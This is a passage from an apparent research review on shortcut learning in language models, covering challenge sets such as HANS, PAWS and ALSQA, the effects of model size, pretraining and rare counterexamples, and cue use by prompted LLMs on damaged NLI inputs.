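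They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and about 0 if they are unrelated. The last column shows how much a large RoBERTa relied on SQuAD's shortcuts after training on each dataset.

| Dataset | Agreement with the shortcut ranking (τ) | Average drop after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
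| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD's own validation set | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Accuracy on NaturalQuestions barely indicated which models relied on shortcuts. Ten models form 45 pairs, and a τ of 0.09 means the two rankings agreed on only about 25 of them. Even accuracy on SQuAD's own validation set was a far better indicator. A large T5 model ranked first on both NaturalQuestions and NewsQA, although its average drop of 4.7% was clearly worse than the best model's 3.6%.

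One reason is that the datasets share shortcuts. Models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD itself. A shortcut learned on one dataset can therefore raise a model's score on another. But shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA agreed best with the shortcut ranking. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that unusual formatting is part of the problem with SearchQA and NaturalQuestions, whose passages contain markers or references that the models had not seen.

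With only ten models, two or three pairs account for the difference between 0.81 and 0.70, so the study does not show that TriviaQA is a better test than SQuAD's own questions. The measure of reliance is also imperfect, because questions a shortcut can't solve may be harder in other ways. A contrast set largely avoids this problem, since the original and edited questions share most of their text.

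## Model size, training length and rare counterexamples in fine-tuning

Of the ten SQuAD models Štefánik and colleagues ranked, a large ELECTRA relied on shortcuts least and the smaller BERT most. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022) tested whether size generally makes this difference. They fine-tuned smaller and larger versions of the same encoders for shorter or longer periods and measured how much each relied on word overlap. On NLI, larger size and longer training both greatly reduced this reliance, but the results on two other tasks were more mixed.

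### Size and training length on HANS

The encoders were BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which is pretrained to detect words that another model has replaced. Because scores on HANS vary so much between runs, Bandel and colleagues fine-tuned each model six times, with different random seeds and learning rates, and reported the median. They tested each model after one epoch (one pass through the training data) and after six epochs.

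Their measure of reliance on overlap is the HEUR score:

HEUR = accuracy where the heuristic is right − accuracy where the heuristic is wrong

A model that always follows the heuristic scores 100, and a perfect model scores 0. The table gives results for models trained on MNLI and tested on the overlap part of HANS. The last column, the mean of the two accuracies, was added for this report.

| Model | Epochs | MNLI | Heuristic right | Heuristic wrong | HEUR | Mean |
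|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 93.7 | 50 |
| BERT, large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 63.5 | 59 |
| BERT, base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 | 53 |
| BERT, large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 14.6 | 75 |
| RoBERTa, base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 89.7 | 55 |
| RoBERTa, large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 18.4 | 91 |
| RoBERTa, base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 21.2 | 87 |
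| RoBERTa, large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 7.2 | 96 |

(The paper prints 4.2 as the last HEUR score, but the two accuracies differ by 7.2.)

After one epoch, the larger RoBERTa got 81.4% of the heuristic-inconsistent pairs right and the smaller one only 9.7%, though their MNLI scores were less than two points apart. Five more epochs raised the smaller model's accuracy on these pairs to 76.8% and its MNLI score by about one point.

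However, a low HEUR score doesn't mean that a model has learned inference. Because half the pairs here are entailments, the score depends only on how often a model answers "entailment", and that rate is 50% plus half the HEUR score. Answering by coin toss also gives a HEUR of 0. After six epochs, the smaller BERT's score had fallen from 93.7 to 18.5. The longer training made its answers less one-sided, but not many more of them were right. It answered "entailment" to 62.0% of the pairs where that was correct and to 56.5% of those where it was not, so its mean accuracy was 53%, close to chance.

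The same problem appears in even smaller BERTs. After six epochs, a BERT with 11 million parameters had a better HEUR (28.4) than a model with 41 million (37.1), but its mean accuracy was just under 50%. Mean accuracy supports the case for larger models. The larger BERT rose from 59% to 75% with longer training, and both RoBERTas ended well above chance.

### Paraphrases with the same words

The second task is deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The training data was Quora Question Pairs (QQP), about 364,000 pairs from the website Quora. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) reports about a thousand QQP pairs in which both questions use exactly the same words, and only 20% of these differed in meaning. A model can therefore do well by assuming that questions with the same words mean the same thing.

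Zhang and colleagues built a test where this fails by swapping words of the same type within a sentence and keeping the result only if a language model scored it as natural. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can a good person become bad?" People then corrected or rejected awkward sentences, and five others judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. Bandel and colleagues tested on the 677 held-out pairs made from Quora questions.

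| Model | Epochs | HEUR, base | HEUR, large | Non-paraphrases right, base | Non-paraphrases right, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 1 | 84.4 | 76.0 | 9.3% | 19.0% |
| RoBERTa | 6 | 68.2 | 70.9 | 21.9% | 23.9% |
| ELECTRA | 1 | 71.8 | 74.5 | 17.5% | 23.9% |
| ELECTRA | 6 | 54.4 | 51.7 | 35.1% | 42.0% |

In two of the four comparisons, the larger model had the worse HEUR score, but the score makes it look worse than it was. The larger models got more of the non-paraphrases right in all four comparisons. They also got more of the paraphrases right, and in those two cases the gain on paraphrases was bigger.

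Even so, the gains from size were small, and all the models did badly on PAWS. The best one, the larger ELECTRA after six epochs, classified 56.6% of the test pairs correctly. Only 28.2% of the pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "no" would have scored 71.8%.

The models have the capacity for this task. Zhang and colleagues found that BERT scored 33% on PAWS after training on QQP alone, and 85% once they added 12,000 PAWS pairs. A model that ignores word order could not learn the task even from these pairs.

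### Questions with and without an answer

Bandel and colleagues made a reading comprehension test, ALSQA, from SQuAD 2.0. They took questions that share few content words with their passage and had trained annotators reword them with the passage's vocabulary, without changing the meaning. One of the 365 resulting questions is "Who made Edward the Confessor into an Earl?" Nearly all its words occur in the passage, but there Edward makes someone else an earl, so the question has no answer. A model that relies on word overlap will treat it as answerable.

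When ELECTRA only had to say whether a question had an answer, size helped and longer training hardly did.

| ELECTRA | SQuAD 2.0, 1 epoch | Unanswerable ALSQA questions right, 1 epoch | HEUR, 1 epoch | HEUR, 6 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | 72.3% | 31.4% | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| base | 83.5% | 53.7% | 37.1 | 35.9 |
| large | 90.3% | 71.4% | 18.1 | 18.8 |

The ordinary score also rose steeply with model size, unlike on MNLI. The larger models may be better at recognising unanswerable questions regardless of which words the questions share with the passage, so ALSQA is weaker evidence about the overlap shortcut than HANS.

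Bandel and colleagues suspect that measuring after one epoch was too late to see the effect of training length. Halfway through the first epoch, the large ELECTRA's HEUR was a few points worse than at the end of training, so the model may have adopted the shortcut and dropped it early on. In models trained to mark the answer itself, five more epochs improved ELECTRA's HEUR by 5 to 16 points but worsened RoBERTa's by 1 to 3.

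### Learning from a few counterexamples

A larger model sees the same fine-tuning data as a smaller one, so why would it come away with a different rule? Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, argue that pretrained models learn from the few training examples that contradict the shortcut. In MNLI they counted 727 pairs where every hypothesis word occurs in the premise and the label is not entailment. (McCoy and colleagues counted 261, presumably because they matched words more strictly.)

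To test this, they sorted MNLI's non-entailed pairs by overlap and removed more and more of them, starting with the highest. Accuracy on HANS fell steadily. Once 6.4% of the data was gone, most pretrained models did no better than chance, like models without any pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect. Since 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, the models had probably been learning from pairs with high but incomplete overlap as well as from the 727 with complete overlap.

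The HANS scores for each rule support the same conclusion. Of the 727 counterexamples, 85% contradict only the broad overlap rule, not the narrower subsequence and constituent rules. BERT-base scored 76% on the overlap part of HANS, but 59% on the constituent part and 53% on the subsequence part.

This account also explains why longer training helps. When Tu and colleagues trained BERT for up to 20 epochs, its accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The training loss on high-overlap counterexamples took more than 15 epochs to approach zero.

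Rare counterexamples would have their effect late because they contribute little to the total loss until the model fits the ordinary pairs. At the start, a model that gives each label a probability of one-third has a loss of about 1.1 on every pair, so the 727 counterexamples make up 0.2% of the total loss. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model then learns the overlap rule and much else, and that its loss falls to 0.01 on ordinary pairs but rises to 5 on the counterexamples. The counterexamples now account for almost half of the total, which can fall much further only if the model learns to label them correctly.

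That is compatible with a preference for low sensitivity. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that a network's sensitivity rises during training, and a rule that handles the counterexamples has to respond to differences that the overlap rule ignores. But the preference doesn't explain why a larger network would learn more from the same counterexamples, because Hahn and Rofin's lower bound on the sharpness of sensitive functions doesn't get weaker as a network gets wider.

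PAWS is harder partly because its counterexamples are harder to learn from. QQP contains only 247 non-paraphrases with identical words. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each test, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, while accuracy on PAWS climbed slowly to about 90%. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and have more complex grammar.

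Training BERT on QQP together with related datasets, such as MNLI and SNLI, raised its score on PAWS from 36% to 46%. Removing 228 counterexamples from QQP lowered the score to 38%, whereas removing 727 from MNLI made little difference. The extra data seems to have helped BERT learn from the counterexamples already in QQP.

### Strengthening and weakening the minority

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) tested the role of these minority examples differently, by changing how strongly the examples affect training without adding or removing any.

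They first trained a very small BERT and treated the examples it got wrong as the minority, on the assumption that a small model relies on shortcuts. They then trained the main model. For each majority example, they picked a random minority example with the same label and mixed the two vectors that the encoder produced:

z = (1 − λ) × majority vector + λ × minority vector

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5, so the majority example always contributes more. For example, a high-overlap pair labeled "entailment" might receive part of the vector of a low-overlap pair with the same label. Overlap then becomes a less reliable sign of entailment, while the features the two pairs share remain useful.

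With this method, BERT-base's score on HANS rose from 62.4% to 75.6%, and its MNLI score barely changed (84.9% to 84.6%). The best of nine earlier methods reached 72.5% on HANS. When Korakakis and colleagues reversed the mixing, so that minority examples received part of a majority vector, accuracy fell on minority examples and rose on majority examples. One would expect this if the distinctive features of minority examples lead a model away from the shortcut.

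The minority here is broader than in Tu and colleagues' experiment. A tiny model's mistakes include nearly all the known counterexamples, but also pairs that are hard for other reasons, so some of the gain may come from emphasis on hard examples in general. The earlier *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports a similar benefit from a simpler method. Further fine-tuning BERT on examples that are difficult for shallow models improved its score on HANS and slightly lowered its score on MNLI.

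Korakakis and colleagues also measured how easily a simple classifier could detect overlap in the models' internal vectors. The score was 2.9 after ordinary training and 2.7 after training with their method, a difference within the margin of error. One of the earlier methods raised the score to 4.5 and still brought BERT to 71.9% on HANS. A model can evidently represent overlap clearly without relying on it alone, which supports Joshi and colleagues' view that a good model needs to use overlap together with other information.

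### Separating size from pretraining data

BERT and RoBERTa each come in two sizes, so the four models allow a rough comparison between the effect of tripling the parameters and the effect of using ten times as much pretraining text.

| Accuracy | BERT, base | BERT, large | RoBERTa, base | RoBERTa, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap part of HANS, 1 epoch (Bandel and colleagues) | 50% | 59% | 55% | 91% |
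| Overlap part of HANS, 6 epochs (Bandel and colleagues) | 53% | 75% | 87% | 96% |
| All of HANS, up to 20 epochs (Tu and colleagues) | 63% | 71% | 74% | 77% |

After six epochs, moving from BERT-base to RoBERTa-base added 35 points, and moving to BERT-large added 23. In Tu and colleagues' results, more pretraining also gave a larger gain than more parameters, 12 points compared with 9. After a single epoch, however, neither change alone helped much, and only the model that combined them did well. More pretraining and more parameters may therefore both reduce how much fine-tuning a model needs before it stops using the shortcut.

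Bandel and colleagues call the effect of model size large, while Tu and colleagues found smaller gains, especially on PAWS. Their results are closer than this suggests. Tu and colleagues averaged over all of HANS, including the parts for which MNLI has few counterexamples, and trained for longer, which let the small models catch up. On the overlap part alone, their RoBERTa-base scored 88.5%, close to the 87% that Bandel and colleagues reported.

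Newer comparisons cover a wider range of sizes. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned seven OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same text. They fine-tuned each model on 16 examples, chose the version that did best on the training task, and tested it on the overlap part of HANS. The table shows each model's gain over the smallest, averaged over ten samples of training data from RTE, the small NLI dataset with two labels.

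| OPT model | Gain on HANS overlap, in points |
|---|---|
| 350 million | 1 |
| 1.3 billion | 2 |
| 2.7 billion | 3 |
| 6.7 billion | 12 |
| 13 billion | 14 |
| 30 billion | 9 |

The pattern was similar with 16 examples from MNLI, where the three largest models gained 7 to 11 points. Another family, Pythia, gained 9 points between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. Size therefore helps when the pretraining text is the same, but not at every step, since OPT did worse with 30 billion parameters than with 13 billion.

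These results also show a limit of Tu and colleagues' explanation. A random sample of 16 MNLI examples will almost never include a non-entailment pair with complete overlap. If the largest models still did better than the small ones on such pairs, the ability must have come from pretraining. With more training examples, the large models improved further on HANS, while the smallest improved only on the training task.

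Larger models still have much room to improve after ordinary fine-tuning. In Korakakis and colleagues' tests, increasing Google's T5 from about 770 million to 3 billion parameters raised accuracy only from 77.8% to 78.9% on HANS and from 50.1% to 51.2% on PAWS. Their mixing method raised the larger T5's PAWS score to 65.1%. Increasing GPT-2 from about 350 million to 750 million parameters added almost 10 points on HANS but less than 3 on PAWS.

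For other kinds of spurious correlation, size may not help. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) describes models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters that learned facts about invented people and were trained to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. Stronger spurious correlations in the training data made the models worse at both tasks, and the larger models declined as much as the smaller ones. However, this setup is quite different from NLI, and all these models are small by current standards.

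### Better prediction of unusual sentences

Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from counterexamples because they handle unusual text better in general. They took 3,000 sentences from new Wikipedia articles, ranked them by the probability that three GPT-2 models gave them, and compared perplexity on the top and bottom fifths. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between when guessing a hidden word.

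| | Probable sentences, base | Probable sentences, large | Improbable sentences, base | Improbable sentences, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.5 | 2.4 | 11.2 | 9.5 |
| RoBERTa | 2.4 | 2.2 | 14.1 | 9.4 |

The larger models' perplexity was 4% to 8% lower on probable sentences and 15% to 33% lower on improbable ones. The difference is much smaller when measured by the logarithm of perplexity, which is what the models are trained to minimize. By that measure, the larger BERT model improved by about 5% on probable sentences and 7% on improbable ones, and the larger RoBERTa model by about 10% and 15%.

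The link to shortcuts is also indirect, because predicting a word in a rare sentence differs from learning a rule from a rare training example. Bandel and colleagues did not test whether models that do one well also do the other. If they are right, the benefit of size has little to do with sensitivity. A larger model would have the same preference for simple rules but would need fewer counterexamples to overcome it.

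### A learned preference for linguistic features

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested how the amount of pretraining data affects which rule a model tends to learn in fine-tuning. They pretrained versions of RoBERTa on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the original RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion.

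They then fine-tuned these models on 20 artificial tasks that two rules could solve. Each task paired one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features. In one task, every positive sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while the negative sentences had neither. They then tested the models on sentences with only one of the two features to see which rule each model had learned.

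Most of the models could learn either the surface feature or the linguistic one when only that feature predicted the label, but two of the linguistic features required at least 100 million words of pretraining. When both features predicted the label, all the models except the original RoBERTa mostly used the surface feature. The original often used the linguistic one, though far from always. Models therefore needed much less pretraining to represent linguistic features than to rely on them over surface features.

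Warstadt and colleagues also replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with counterexamples to the surface rule.

| Words of pretraining | Counterexamples needed before linguistic rules prevailed |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | few or none |

In one task, 10 counterexamples among 10,000 sentences were enough for the original RoBERTa to stop relying on the shortcut. More pretraining made each counterexample more effective, which fits Tu and colleagues' account well. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the amount of pretraining text, because Warstadt and colleagues also tried smaller networks when they used less text.

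The models' choices of surface features only partly fit a preference for low sensitivity. Most of the models ignored sentence length in favour of the linguistic feature, even without counterexamples. A rule based on length has zero sensitivity to replacing words, so the models should have chosen it if networks simply preferred the least sensitive rule. The surface feature they relied on most was capitalisation, where the positive sentences were in title case. That signal is repeated across the sentence, like the redundant markers in Vasudeva and colleagues' experiment, so this result is at least consistent with a preference for low sensitivity.

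### How easily a model can extract a feature

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, propose a more general explanation. A fine-tuned model's choice between two features should depend on how easily it can extract each one, and on how many counterexamples it sees. They measured ease of extraction by description length, which Shinoda and colleagues later used for reading comprehension and which is short when a model learns a feature quickly. For a target feature *t* and a spurious feature *s*,

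relative extractability of t = (description length of s) / (description length of t)

A value above 1 means that the target feature is the easier one to extract.

One experiment used an LSTM and artificial strings of ten numbers, each number drawn from 50,000 possible values. The spurious feature was whether the string contained a 2. The table shows how much harder some of the target features were.

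| Target feature | Description length, in thousands of bits |
|---|---|
| the string contains a 1 | 0.29 |
| the first two numbers are equal | 176 |
| two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242 |
| the first and last numbers are equal | 398 |

With counterexamples in just 0.1% of the data, the LSTM learned to detect whether the string contained a 1, but it failed to learn whether the first and last numbers were equal even with many counterexamples.

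Sensitivity doesn't explain these differences. If the first and last numbers are equal, changing either one changes the answer. If they differ, changing either one to match the other also changes it, so the sensitivity is 2 in both cases. The rule about containing a 1 works like the keyword rule for "not", so its sensitivity is 1 when the string has a single 1 and 10 when it has none. The first-and-last rule took a thousand times as many bits, but it isn't the more sensitive of the two. The difficulty seems to come from comparing two numbers that could each be any of 50,000, and word overlap requires the same kind of comparison.

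The researchers then fine-tuned pretrained models to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, using 20 pairs of features. One target was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and one spurious feature was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. For each pair, they found the smallest share of counterexamples the model needed to be almost perfect. Models needed fewer counterexamples when the target was more extractable, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the target was clearly easier to extract than the spurious feature, models learned the right rule without counterexamples.

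Lovering and colleagues say they have not shown that extractability is the cause. Their measure is also similar to the outcome it predicts, because they computed it by fine-tuning the whole network on one feature at a time. They used how quickly a model learns each feature alone to predict which it learns when both are available. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies the same measure to models trained with rewards instead of labelled examples.

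The low-sensitivity account had no way to find out beforehand which features a network has, and extractability provides one. If pretraining makes "who did what to whom" as easy to extract as "which words match", the correct rule becomes a simple function of the encoder's features, and a preference for simple functions no longer favours the shortcut. But that preference is for rules that are simple in terms of those features, not for functions whose output changes with only a few of the words.

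### Fine-tuning can install the shortcut

If pretraining supplies the knowledge of grammar, fine-tuning on a small biased dataset might damage it. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* by turning each NLI pair into a sentence with a gap, such as "The actors that danced saw the author? ___, the actors saw the author." They checked whether RoBERTa-large gave the highest probability to "yes", "maybe" or "no". This works without fine-tuning, so they could compare the model before and after fine-tuning.

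| RoBERTa-large | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy | QQP (F1) | PAWS (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 |
| After fine-tuning on 512 examples per label | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving the weights | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 |

Fine-tuning made the model much better at MNLI and QQP but worse on both challenge sets. On the overlap part of HANS, its median accuracy fell below 10% on non-entailed pairs and reached 100% on entailed ones. The model had relied less on the overlap rule before, so it learned the rule from the fine-tuning examples.

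The size of the training sample explains much of this. By Tu and colleagues' count, 1,536 random MNLI pairs would contain about three counterexamples with complete overlap. The same kind of model scored 77% on HANS after training on all of MNLI, compared with 63% without any fine-tuning. Models seem to learn the shortcut from a small sample and overcome it after enough passes through a large one. This agrees with Hahn and Rofin's finding that transformers trained on small samples generalized to the missing inputs with functions less sensitive than the true one.

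The penalty in the last row of the table limits how far fine-tuning can move the weights θ from their pretrained values θ*:

loss = α × (ordinary loss) + (1 − α) × (λ/2) × the sum of (θ − θ*)² over all weights

It restored about two-thirds of the accuracy lost on HANS while lowering the MNLI score by less than two points. Freezing some of the network's layers had mixed results. Varying the number of epochs made little difference, which suggests that the shortcut resulted from the number of examples rather than the number of training steps.

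Mosbach and colleagues found the opposite trend in their large OPT models, which did better on HANS as they trained on more examples. They attribute the difference to size, since RoBERTa-large has only about 350 million parameters and their own models of that size also failed to improve. That is plausible, but OPT is also trained to predict the next word while RoBERTa predicts masked words, and Mosbach and colleagues removed the neutral pairs from MNLI. Some of their results also come from selecting the version of each model that scored best on HANS, which makes the models look better than they would if only MNLI were available for selection. Even 50 HANS examples were enough to select well.

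In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) found signs that fine-tuning also adds shortcuts to newer models trained to follow instructions. They subtracted each model's original weights from its fine-tuned ones and split the difference into components, ordered from largest to smallest. Removing the smallest components reduced reliance on shortcuts while keeping most of the accuracy. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, this cut the accuracy gap caused by the shortcut by a factor of up to five, and accuracy fell by less than two points. Removing the largest components or random ones worked less well, as did restricting the update to a few components during training. In these models, at least part of the shortcut was therefore in the changes made by fine-tuning and could be separated from most of what the model had learned about the task.

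## Shortcuts in large language models used by prompting

A prompted model does not undergo the fine-tuning that taught Utama and colleagues' RoBERTa a shortcut, but it may still have learned cues during pretraining or may pick them up from the examples in its prompt. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that prompted models keep much of their accuracy on MNLI even when words that a human reader would need are removed from the input. Interpreting this result requires distinguishing between being able to use a cue, using it and being misled by it.

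### Ability, harmless use and error

The invented examples below all use the hypothesis "The museum is not open on Mondays", in which "not" is a cue for contradiction.

| Finding | Premise | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| It can use the cue. | none | It answers "contradiction", which is the best guess. |
| It uses the cue where this does no harm. | The museum opens every day. | It correctly answers "contradiction", but gets the pair wrong if "closed" replaces "not open". |
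| The cue misleads it. | The museum closes on Mondays. | It answers "contradiction", though the correct answer is "entailment". |

Srikanth and Rudinger argued that a model that can guess an answer without the premise may still use the premise when it is given. Challenge sets like HANS show whether a cue misleads a model, but to detect cue use that doesn't cause errors, researchers have to remove the cue. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) uses this idea to define shortcut reasoning as answering correctly when a hint is present and incorrectly once it is removed.

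### Removing words from the input

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis damaged the text of NLI pairs in 19 ways. They deleted all the words of one class (such as nouns), kept only certain classes, shuffled the words or removed the premise. They then calculated how much of a model's above-chance accuracy survived:

R = 100 × (accuracy on damaged text − chance) / (accuracy on intact text − chance)

A fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 87.8% on intact MNLI pairs and 72.8% when the nouns were removed. Chance is 33.3%, so it kept 39.5 of its 54.5 points above chance, or 72%.

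Damaged text also pushes prompted models towards a single answer. When nouns were removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of MNLI pairs, up from 52% on intact text, and retained only 22% of its performance as measured by raw accuracy. To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each label's average score over all pairs from its score for a given pair, then chose the label with the highest result. This cancels any constant preference for one label, and it raised DeepSeek's retained performance to 49%.

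The table shows the percentage that each model retained without nouns. All the models except Grok 4.7 answered directly, without reasoning first.

| Model | MNLI | RTE | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 | 19 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 30 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 40 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 40 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 48 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 37 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 29 | 25 |
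| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 17 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 43 | 34 | 38 |

(The ANLI figures average its three rounds, and the RoBERTa tested on ANLI is a larger one. Mistral and Grok return no label scores, so their figures use raw accuracy.)

The models that answered directly retained 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had to fool models that used such cues. For six of these eight models, the percentage on RTE was between those on MNLI and ANLI. A simple hypothesis-only classifier did worse than chance on RTE, so its hypotheses probably contain few cues.

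Model size made little difference. The OLMo 3 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, which had the same training data, retained 68% and 70% on MNLI without nouns, and both retained 52% when the words were shuffled. The larger model was ten points more accurate on intact ANLI, but without nouns it retained only 19%, compared with 14% for the smaller one.

Two models from one family are weak evidence about the effect of model size. The result is also compatible with the finding that larger fine-tuned encoders do better on HANS, because retained accuracy measures how well a model does with the remaining words, while HANS measures how often word overlap misleads it.

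### Cues or memorised test items

MNLI has been available for years, so a model might have seen its test pairs during pretraining and recognise them even when they are damaged. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public pretraining data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, for 13-word sequences from the test pairs. They found the premises of 72% of the pairs in ANLI's first round and 71% in its second, but only 21% in MNLI. Long hypotheses rarely appeared for either dataset (1% to 4%). If exposure to the text made models robust to damage, they should have done better on damaged ANLI than on damaged MNLI.

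The researchers also compared pairs whose premise was in the data with pairs whose premise was not, using four models, four test sets and five kinds of damage. Only 7 of the 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, compared with about four expected by chance, and these differences went in both directions.

In a third test, Qwen3.8-27B had to guess a missing word that did not occur elsewhere in the pair. It guessed correctly in 29% of MNLI pairs and in 27% to 34% of pairs in the three ANLI rounds, so it showed no more familiarity with MNLI than with ANLI.

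These checks would miss paraphrased copies of a benchmark. They also covered only test pairs, and a model could have learned the writers' habits from MNLI's training pairs without memorising any test pairs. Without the premise, OLMo 3 32B retained 39% of its above-chance accuracy on MNLI, or an accuracy of about 55%. A classifier that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained on MNLI's hypotheses alone scored 54.3%. OLMo had therefore learned the cues in the hypotheses, or something equally useful, before it was prompted.

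Like Gururangan and colleagues, the researchers used their classifier to split MNLI's test pairs into easy and hard ones. If cues explain the retained accuracy, damaging the input should lower accuracy less on the easy pairs. Removing nouns lowered OLMo 3 32B's accuracy 7.5 points less on the easy pairs than on the hard ones. The difference was 10.2 points with shuffled words and 18.1 points without a premise. The smaller OLMo and Qwen showed the same pattern.

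When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only nouns and verbs, the pattern reversed, and the easy pairs lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more than the hard ones. This edit removes function words, including "not", "no" and "never", which are among MNLI's strongest cues.

The other five models did not show the pattern consistently on MNLI. GPT-4o even lost 9.2 points more on its easy pairs than on its hard ones when the nouns were missing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suggest that the models they accessed through an online service may use cues that their classifier cannot detect, such as word overlap. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports some evidence of this in another prompted model, Qwen2.5-72B, which tended to be less accurate on NLI pairs involving metaphors when the two sentences shared fewer words. But those pairs also tended to be longer, so overlap may not be the cause.

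### New items with and without cues

To rule out memorisation of test items, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new pairs, with premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. For most of them, two language models outside the experiment wrote the hypotheses in two styles. In one style, they followed MNLI's original instructions and saw examples from it, which produced 168 usable pairs. In the other, the instructions ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions, which produced 148. Volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended answers. (The other 52 pairs came from revisions of Wikipedia articles.)

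The table shows the range of above-chance accuracy that the models retained.

| Damage | MNLI-style pairs | Pairs without the known cues |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns removed | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs kept | 42–59% | 62–74% |

All eight prompted models retained more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs when the nouns were missing. Seven were also tested with the function words missing, and all seven retained less on those pairs. No model can have seen these pairs before, so memorisation cannot explain the difference.

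The reversal is weaker evidence for shortcuts than it looks, because a contradiction can depend on the word "not", as Joshi and colleagues pointed out. Negation words appear in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-free ones, so deleting them would mislead a careful reader too. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, so they may keep more useful nouns and verbs.

The cues also don't explain the whole difference between MNLI and ANLI. Even the cue-free pairs retained 37% to 57% without nouns, well above ANLI's 14% to 29%. ANLI's longer premises and harder inferences may account for some of the gap.

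On intact text, the models scored 93% to 98% on the cue-free pairs and 98% to 100% on the MNLI-style pairs, so they can draw these inferences without the known cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that tests on damaged input measure the benchmark as much as the model, since both cues and inference can raise a model's MNLI score.

The accuracy gap between easy and hard pairs also gives some idea of how often cues mislead these models on intact text. OLMo 3 32B scored 93.6% on the easy pairs and 87.4% on the hard, a gap of about 6 points. The best model that Gururangan and colleagues tested in 2018 had a gap of more than 23 points on a similar split. Hypothesis cues therefore seem to cause far fewer errors than they once did, although a low-sensitivity rule based on them would still do well on MNLI.

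A model can also stay accurate on damaged inputs for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. On yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, five models retained 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without seeing the evidence passage. The questions contained no cues that a simple classifier could use on new test sets, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis think the models had probably already learned the answers. A model that ignores the passage for this reason has low sensitivity to it but has not learned a shortcut from the dataset.

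### Questions answerable from the options alone

The multiple-choice equivalent of a hypothesis-only classifier is a model that sees the answer options but not the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 language models this way on three benchmarks, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% of the questions right on ARC, a school science test.

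They then read the reasoning that three of the models wrote. Some of it was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. But the models often tried to infer the missing question and answer that. When they did this on ARC, the inferred question matched the real one 83% of the time if they chose the right option and 9% if they chose a wrong one. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so the researchers treat it as tentative evidence.

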